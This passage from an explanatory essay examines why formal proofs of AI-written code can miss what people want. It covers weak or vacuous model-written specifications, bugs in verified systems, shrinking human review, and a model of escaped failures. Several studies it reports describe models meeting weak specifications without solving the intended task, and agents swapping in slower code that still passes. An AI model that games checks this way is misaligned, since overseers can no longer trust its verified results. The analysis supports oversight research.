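The manager could ask for a proof that every file in the ZIP is one of this customer's invoices from the chosen period. An empty ZIP satisfies this requirement, just as the empty list satisfied GPT-4's specification, so an agent could write a function that always returns an empty ZIP and prove it correct. The same repair works here, which is to require that a file is in the ZIP if and only if it is one of this customer's invoices from the period. This rules out both missing invoices and other customers' invoices.

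The specification still sets no limit on time or memory, because its postcondition covers only the contents of the finished file. The proof also covers only the function that builds the ZIP, so a stranger can still download the file if the emailed links are unprotected.

The precondition can hide a gap too. The solver may need to assume that the start date is not later than the end date. If the agent adds this as a precondition, the proof no longer covers the case where the bookkeeper mixes up the two boxes. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a similar example from a model-written specification for a function that swaps upper and lower case. The function correctly returns "+" unchanged, but the precondition excludes that input, so the proof doesn't cover it.

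The specification also needs a formal definition of "this customer's invoices". The obvious choice is every invoice whose account number matches the signed-in account. With that definition, the proof would guarantee that the building firm with two accounts receives only half of its invoices.

### Finding gaps while writing formally

Translating prose into a formal language might expose such gaps, because the writer has to be exact. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues had small teams of students turn a written description of the Tamagotchi, a toy pet, into precise models. The teams used seven specification languages, from mathematical notations to diagrams, and each team spent at least 100 hours. The description contained 57 known defects, including 38 ambiguities and 13 omissions.

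Teams at the University of Kaiserslautern could send questions to the person playing the customer. On average, they reported 39% of the omissions but only 14% of the ambiguities. They resolved another 57% of the ambiguities correctly without reporting them, often without noticing that they had made a choice, and misinterpreted about 20%. At the Technical University of Munich, where the customer was not involved until the end, teams misinterpreted 37% of the ambiguities. This comparison included only three teams from each university, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

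Formal languages therefore seem better at revealing omissions than ambiguities. But Kamsties and colleagues counted only omissions that a reader could detect without knowing the subject, such as an input with no defined response, which excludes the omission of a customer's second account. Formalization can also make an unnoticed ambiguity harder to find. To formalize the manager's original line 2, an engineer would have to choose the issue date or the payment date, and the formula would not show that another reading had existed.

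### Misreading formal statements

Someone then has to read the formula and judge whether it matches what people want. In *Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people whether rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for behaviour over time, would keep a player in a simple computer game safe and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve specifications, including faulty ones, and those who already knew formal methods were often overconfident.

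*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found recurring misreadings of linear temporal logic among both students and researchers. Some participants missed how the logic's standard "until" differs from the English word. In everyday English, "the turnstile stays locked until somebody pays" does not promise that anybody will pay, but in linear temporal logic the payment must eventually happen.

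Formulas about the contents of a list or a ZIP file may be easier to read than formulas about time, though the experts who rated GPT-4's specification still overlooked the empty list. If a model translated the formula back into English for the manager, the manager would be approving prose again and would also have to trust the translation.

### Bugs in verified systems

Fully verified software also shows where errors remain after a proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The systems' proofs covered the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, although they searched specifically for protocol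 bugs. Comparable unverified systems have many known protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked well for the parts they covered.

Eleven of the bugs were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, disk and memory. Verdi, for example, deleted its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi could also crash when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover how much memory the verified code would use. Both bugs came from false assumptions about the software's surroundings, which Jackson calls E.

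Another three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of these could have let incorrect programs pass. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's code made sure that each request took effect only once, even if the network delivered it twice. Without this protection, a duplicated payment instruction could charge a customer twice. But the specification did not require the protection. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification.

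IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider it part of the property they set out to prove. They added a code comment to make the limit clear. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug because applications generally expect the protection. The disagreement was about what users expected, so the proof could not settle it.

The study covered only three prototypes, so its counts do not show how common such bugs are. It does offer a practical way to look for gaps in a specification by disabling parts of the code and running the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may lack a requirement. Suppose the agent had added a check that customers can download only their own invoices. If the program still verified with the check removed, the manager would learn that the specification did not require it. But the method would not reveal the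 second accounts, because the program has no code dealing with them that could be disabled.

### How much verified code AI can write

Until recently, formal verification was rare because proofs took so much work to write. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could do this work. They gave nine models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof, usually allowing five attempts. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

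In an inspected sample of successful results, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were poor translations of the originals. The models met these specifications without solving the intended tasks.

By August 2026, agents could verify whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) adapted 43 real projects to Lean, with 2,705 formal requirements in total. With 90 minutes per project, the best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the requirements and completed every proof in 27 projects. Several stronger models have come out since.

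Vero also accepts proofs that requirements contradict each other. A checker like this could find contradictions among three or more requirements, which are hard for human reviewers to spot. But Ye and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether consistent requirements are the right ones. They also found five cases in which an agent replaced a hard-to-verify method with a simpler, less efficient one. The new code was correct and met every formal requirement, but the requirements did not cover speed.

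Models now write machine-checked proofs of new results in research mathematics too, so proofs about software will probably keep getting easier to produce. Validation does not get easier in the same way, because proving the invoice download correct more quickly would not save the manager any time in finding out how customers use their accounts.

### When AI writes the formal specification

Models can also write the formal specification, which saves much of the work but makes a successful proof harder to interpret. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier method for generating verified programs, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of short Python tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition. Dafny had proved, for example, that they would finish, but not that they would return the right answer.

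Vempaty and colleagues do not attribute this to the model. The method put the expected results in checks that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and tests only when the program runs, so it would be a mistake to report 99.1% as the share of programs proved correct.

They also built their own system, which required every proof to refer to a separate formal specification. Even then, 11% of the verified programs on one set of Rust tasks and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or tools could explain some of these failures, but a weak specification can easily cause the same kind of failure. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the result be zero or more, a function that returns 0 for 5, 3, 7 will pass verification.

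In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 7,081 verified programs from several older models, including GPT-4o. Only 42.3% of the specifications passed all three checks, which tested whether a specification was nontrivial, classified a set of examples correctly, and was equivalent to a reference specification. One specification for finding the shortest list in a collection required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection.

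The remaining specifications were not all wrong. More than half of those with a warning had one only because Verus could not prove they matched the reference, and a failed proof attempt does not show that they differ. Failing an example is stronger evidence of an error, and 23.6% of the specifications failed at least one. The references were not fully reliable either. Reviewers looked at 61 that had seemed suspicious and marked 36 as possibly defective.

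A model that sees the code may also copy its mistakes into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Models received each program with its written requirement, without being told whether the program was correct, and had to write a formal specification. Some wrong programs passed verification because the specification was too weak to expose the error, or described what the program did instead of what it was required to do. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this. The formal specifications were also worse predictors of whether a program met its requirement than a model's reasoning about the program in ordinary language.

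If an agent writes the code first and the specification afterwards, a successful proof may show only that the agent described its own program accurately. A specification that somebody approves before the agent writes any code avoids this, but can still contain the agent's misunderstanding of the request.

### Proving part of what people want

A proof can still be worth having when it covers only part of what people want. Memory safety, for example, means that a program accesses only the memory it is allowed to, and this requirement is the same for a web browser and an invoice system. Engineers can therefore prove it without asking what the customer wants, and the proof rules out a serious source of security flaws.

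Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the written standards for network data into a specialised formal language. Another tool turns the result into a parser, a program that reads incoming data, and guarantees that the parser is memory-safe. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. If the agents misread a standard, the parser might reject valid data or accept invalid data, but malformed input still could not make the parser read or overwrite memory it should not touch.

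Partial specifications can help even without a proof. In research that Lahiri surveys, models wrote postconditions from descriptions of what Java functions should do. Checking these postconditions while the programs ran caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs. Lahiri also recommends looking for invariants that hold across a whole module, because one can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. A person is more likely to read one invariant than hundreds of formulas.

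One invariant the office supplier could use is that the server never sends an invoice to anyone without permission to see it. The manager can understand this rule, and it covers the invoice page, the ZIP file and the emailed links. To make a proof practical, engineers could route every invoice through one small piece of verified code and test the unverified code around it, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs in their study. Repeating the proof after each change would protect the invoices even when an agent adds features the manager never reviews. The company would still need an accurate list of who may see which accounts.

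## What happens to this form of oversight as AI writes more of the code?

If the company repeats a proof after every change, that proof could protect one rule about invoices for years. But most of what customers want from new features has no such proof, and agents make it easy to add more features. The number of failures that get past supervision therefore depends on how fast models improve at filling gaps in specifications and how fast the number of features grows.

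### A simple model of escaped failures

Suppose a feature has N requirements, including those that nobody wrote down. A share u of them is missing from the specification or wrong in it. For each of these, the model has a chance g of building the wrong thing, and later tests and reviews miss a share m of the resulting failures. The average number of failures that escape per feature is then

N × u × g × m

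If 30% of a program's 100 requirements are unstated or misstated, and the AI has a 40% chance of guessing each of those wrong, it will get 12 wrong on average. Checks that miss half of these failures leave 6 undetected (100 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6). These values are illustrative and do not come from any study.

A company that releases 10 such features a month lets through 60 failures. Suppose better models cut the chance of a wrong guess from 40% to 20%, while cheaper code raises output to 40 features a month. Each feature now has three escaped failures instead of six, but the monthly total rises to 120. The chance of a wrong guess would have to fall to 10% to keep the total at 60 with 40 features.

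A customer who uses the same few features as before would encounter half as many failures, but the maintenance staff would have twice as many to find and repair.

| Kind of change | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Templates, clarifying questions and time spent with users | Fewer unstated or misstated requirements (u) |
| More capable models, or more access to company records | Fewer wrong guesses (g) |
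| Better tests, review and monitoring | Fewer failures missed (m) |
| Features that touch more of the existing system | More requirements per feature (N) |
| Cheaper code | More features per month |

The formula leaves out failures where code breaks a correctly stated requirement, which are mainly what proofs that are easier to produce would prevent. It also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a leaked invoice.

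### What has happened to output and review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests, or accepted sets of code changes, per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use, but they cannot tell how much of the rest came from AI.

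The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing code grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change, because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the earlier shares also held in early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. The number with a human comment still rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were not doing less work.

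Other companies show a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code, and 46% as many on other code, as they had on code in early 2024. AI authorship alone therefore does not explain the decline, unless many developers of the other code used AI without leaving a trace.

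Reviewers also use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. This may help reviewers keep up with the volume of code, but a reviewer who depends on a model's explanation is less likely to notice what the model got wrong.

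People have to read specifications too. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, practitioners reported more reliable agents but more planning and review work, and they used specifications mainly for new features. Many smaller changes therefore have neither a specification nor a careful code review.

### What reverts can and cannot show

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, pull request authors were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

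However, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. As in the simple model, the share of reverts can fall while their total grows. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, but the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. AI may have been introducing more bugs or helping developers clear a backlog.

A revert also requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change. The building firm that receives only half of its invoices may never complain. A download link that strangers can open still works for its owner, and a duplicated function causes no trouble until someone updates only one copy. None of these faults would raise the revert rate. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, so their result is evidence against widespread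 obvious breakage but provides little evidence about unstated requirements.

### How much of the code reaches users

AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

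The last two figures cover slightly different tools. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Even without those agents, saved changes rose 140% while releases rose only 30%. If the averages apply to a typical project, each release contains nearly twice as many changes, so testers have more to examine in each one.

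Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI has not sped up as much, such as review and preparing a release. This work also limits how many unchecked failures reach users. A company that approved changes automatically would release more features and check each one less. The company that He and colleagues studied had begun to approve some changes automatically by the end of their study.

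The table applies the simple model to these growth rates. Every row starts from 10 features and 60 escaped failures a month and assumes that better AI models halve the chance of a wrong guess.

| Assumed growth in features | Features per month | Escaped failures per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, like releases in Demirer and colleagues | 13 | 39 |
| 2.09 times, like output per developer in He and colleagues | 21 | 63 |
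| 3.1 times, like company-wide output in He and colleagues | 31 | 93 |
| 4 times, the earlier illustration | 40 | 120 |

These are scenarios rather than forecasts, because a release or a pull request is not the same as a feature. They show that the total can fall if output grows slowly enough. They assume later checks still miss half of the failures. If less thorough review raised that share to 65%, the second row would be about 82 instead of 63.

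More software also does not always expose more people to failures. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Many of the extra applications had few or no users. The data exclude software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, where a faulty feature may reach every existing customer on its first day.

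### The case that models will infer what people want

If models became good enough at working out what people mean, the chance of a wrong guess might fall faster than output grows, and short specifications could suffice. OpenAI has made such inference an aim. In October 2026 it revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave in general. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. This is a goal, not a test result, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

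The Model Spec also limits how far a model should infer what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails people "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate." A model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences with the user, but not to treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision.

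The invoice download shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose the agent notices two accounts with the same company name and guesses that they belong to one firm. If the guess is right, the building firm gets all of its invoices. But if two unrelated firms share the name, each can now read the other's invoices. An agent that followed OpenAI's guidance would point out the matching names and ask whether the accounts belong to the same firm.

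### Why contracts have gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour in training. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties do not expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

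People can rely on incomplete contracts because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A person whose contract also leaves out vases walks around it, knowing that breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or guilt.

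This example now also supports the optimistic view. Language models have learned many ordinary expectations from text, and a current model would probably avoid the vase without being told to. But ordinary expectations are not always enough, because the right action can depend on facts about particular people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the boxes might hold medical equipment that patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or that the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

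The reasons they give for contracts being incomplete also help separate the gaps a better model could fill from those it could not. The examples in the table are from the invoice download.

| Why the gap exists | Example | What a better model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the case | The customer reverses the dates | Often handle it from knowledge of similar software |
| Writing down every case costs too much | One of the PDFs is damaged | Usually choose something sensible |
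| Only some people have the information | Support staff know about the second account | Ask them or search their emails, if it has access |
| Nobody can describe or check the condition precisely | The code should be easy to change next year | Follow good practice, though nobody can confirm the result yet |
| People have postponed the decision | The company has no rule on who may link accounts | Point out that somebody has to decide |

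People also disagree about some requirements. The building firm's head office may want every invoice in one file, while a branch manager wants the branch's purchases kept private. A model could predict both wishes perfectly and still be unable to determine which one the office supplier should follow.

One answer from contract theory is to decide in advance who has authority over situations the contract doesn't cover. The manager could likewise name the head of customer support to settle questions about linked accounts. The specification would still be incomplete, but the agent would have somebody to ask.

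Breaux and Singhal add that needs people never speak or write about are unlikely to appear in training data, so they expect models to do badly on them. Their argument concerns what a model knows beforehand, so it doesn't rule out an agent learning about these needs by reading a company's records or interviewing its staff.

### What newer models have and have not improved

Newer models seem to meet more of the unstated requirements that many programs share. In Endor Labs' security tests, the share of working solutions that still contained the known flaw was about a third lower for Claude Fable 5.1 than for Claude Sonnet 4, though the comparison is rough because the two models ran in different tools. If the chance of a wrong guess fell by a third while output doubled, the total number of wrong guesses in the simple model would still rise by a third.

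Progress looks much weaker where a requirement depends on a policy that only the owner knows, such as which data to withhold from a user. Recent agents almost never got such requirements right in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra did well on freelance tasks, but partly because a simulated client supplied the missing requirements, so the model didn't have to infer them.

None of these tests followed the same unstated requirements through several generations of models. A study by He and colleagues looked for an extra gain among AI users after three model releases and found none, but it measured the number of pull requests, not whether the code met anyone's needs. The evidence therefore supports each view for a different kind of gap.

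The simple model uses an average, which can hide this difference. The next table splits the 30 unstated or misstated requirements into two groups, with illustrative values that give the same six escapes per feature.

| Knowledge needed | Requirements | Chance of a wrong guess | Wrong guesses | Share that checks miss | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20 | 15% | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Specific to the company | 10 | 90% | 9 | 60% | 5.4 |
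| Total | 30 | 40% | 12 | 50% | 6.0 |

Checks miss more in the second row because reviewers from outside the support team lack the same knowledge that the model lacks. A model that never guessed wrong about general matters would only reduce the failures that get through from 6.0 to 5.4 per feature, which is still 216 a month at 40 features a month. Giving the agent a year of support emails might help more than a better model would, because it could reduce the 90%.

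### One habit, many systems

The simple model describes one company, but thousands of companies may use the same coding model. When many programmers fill the same gap in a specification, their guesses vary, so any one mistake appears in only some of the systems. A coding model tends to make the same guess repeatedly, as Richter and Papadakis found with unclear tasks.

Suppose 1,000 companies each ask for an invoice download, and every guess about the end date has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the guesses are independent, about 100 companies will have the fault, and nearly always between 80 and 120. If all 1,000 companies use a model with one fixed habit, there is a 90% chance that none has the fault and a 10% chance that all of them do. The average is 100 either way, but in the second case all 1,000 companies could be missing their last day's invoices at the end of the same month.

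Real systems would fall somewhere between these extremes, because companies write different specifications and have different existing code. A shared fault is still more dangerous in some ways. An attacker who finds it in one company's software can try the same attack on the others, and comparing two companies' products may not reveal it if an agent with the same habit built both.

When a model repeats the same fault in many companies' code, the repetition can also make repairs easier. Once one company reports the fault, others can search their own code for the same pattern, and the model's developer can try to stop the next version from producing it. A new version would not repair software that is already running, so each company would still have to find and fix the fault in its own code.

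### Which checks suit which failures

No single check covers every kind of gap, so a company has to choose where to spend people's time. Six common checks address different failures in the invoice download.

| Check | Failures it suits | Use in the invoice download | Main human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | False assumptions and missing prohibitions that could cause serious harm | Ask how a stranger could obtain an invoice | Several hours per feature from people who know the business |
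| Default security rules | Common security omissions | Refuse every request unless a rule allows it | A specialist to write the rules and somebody to decide exceptions |
| Limited permissions | Changes outside the task | Let the agent read the invoice table but not alter it | Setting up access and handling requests for more |
| Sampled code review | Poor structure and choices the agent did not report | Notice the second copy of the account function | An experienced programmer's time for each sampled change |
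| Staged release | Crashes, slowness and other problems that users notice | Offer the download to a few customers first, including a large one | Support staff to collect reports, and a slower launch |
| Monitoring in use | Silent failures and assumptions that stop being true | Compare downloads with customers' ledgers | Somebody to investigate alerts for as long as the feature exists |

Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards to the ways the system could cause it. A company can usually name a few serious harms, even if it cannot list every action that leads to them. The people doing the analysis still have to know the system and its customers. A group made up only of programmers might trace how a stranger could open an emailed link but never mention the second account.

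As AI produces more features, some oversight work grows faster than the rest. A company can write its default security rules once and apply them to every feature, and it can reuse most of its permission settings, but it needs a new hazard analysis for each feature. If four people each spend two hours on an analysis, 10 features a month take 80 hours and 40 take 320, about two full-time jobs. Most companies would have to reserve hazard analysis for features that handle private data, move money or delete records.

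Sampled review is better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. Suppose a programmer reads a random 10% of changes and notices half of the faults in them. The programmer has a 5% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one change. If an agent repeats the fault in 50 changes, the chance of catching at least one copy rises to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For rare but serious faults, it makes more sense to read every change to the code where they could occur, such as the code that controls access to invoices. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

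A staged release can reveal a problem only if it includes customers the problem affects. If a problem affects one customer in 200, a first stage of 100 randomly chosen customers has about a 39% chance of including anyone affected. A stage of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone, but that person would still have to notice the problem and report it. A customer whose invoices reached a stranger would see nothing unusual, so a staged release cannot replace the access rules.

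Monitoring can catch some failures that customers do not report, if the company measures the right thing. A count of successful downloads would include every incomplete file the building firm received. The office supplier could instead watch its support inbox, since the feature was meant to end the monthly requests for invoices. If customers still ask for invoices after downloading their ZIP files, the support staff can find out which invoices are missing.
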